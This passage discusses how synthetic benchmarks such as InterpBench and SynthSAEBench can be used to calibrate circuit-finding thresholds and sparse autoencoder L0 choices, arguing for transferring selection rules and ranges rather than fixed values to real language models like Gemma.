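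A researcher could run ACDC on these models at several values of its threshold $\tau$ to see which value recovers the known circuit. *InterpBench* reports that circuit-finding methods behave similarly on its models and on natural ones. But its circuits carry out small, clearly defined tasks, and the models' other components don't contribute to them. A threshold tuned on these circuits could be too strict for a natural model in which a behaviour depends on thousands of connections.

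### From one level to a range

The main objection to all these synthetic tests is that their results apply to real models only if the planted features resemble real ones in frequency, correlation and dimension. Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, which real features are not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, or how correlated, hierarchical or overlapping to make the planted ones.

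Some of these unknowns hardly matter. For example, if directions are random, the number of features has little effect on a feature's largest overlap with any other. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that overlap is a cosine similarity of about 0.1 for a million features and 0.15 for a trillion.

Other assumptions change the answer. Halving how often features fire roughly halves the true L0. In SynthSAEBench, making feature strengths more variable improves the match between directions but makes firing harder to detect. Stronger correlations raise explained variance but slightly reduce detection accuracy. If several features share a plane, as in the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, an autoencoder may not recover them individually even at the correct $k$.

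Researchers therefore can't carry over a specific L0, such as 25, from SynthSAEBench to a language model, but they may be able to carry over a rule for finding it, such as choosing the L0 with the lowest average cosine similarity. They could apply the rule to many synthetic datasets with different assumptions and compare its choice with the L0 that best recovers the planted features. If the best L0 ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 times the rule's choice across these datasets, and the rule gives 200 for Gemma, they should recommend a range of 160 to 300.

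Researchers could narrow the range by dropping synthetic datasets that behave unlike the model, such as those whose curve of reconstruction error against L0 has a different shape. But datasets with very different features might fit the real measurements equally well. A rule may also fail altogether under some assumptions. For example, one SAEBench test measures how well removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier. Across Chanin's synthetic datasets, the correlation between the test's score and the true quality of the directions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

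Adding artificial features to a language model's real activations would avoid some of the guesswork, because the surrounding features would be the model's own. Researchers would choose each planted feature's direction, frequency and strength, train autoencoders at several values of L0, and record which planted features each one recovers. This would show how rare or weak a feature can be before an autoencoder with a given L0 misses it. But the planted features would still need realistic correlations with the model's own features, and nobody knows what those correlations are.
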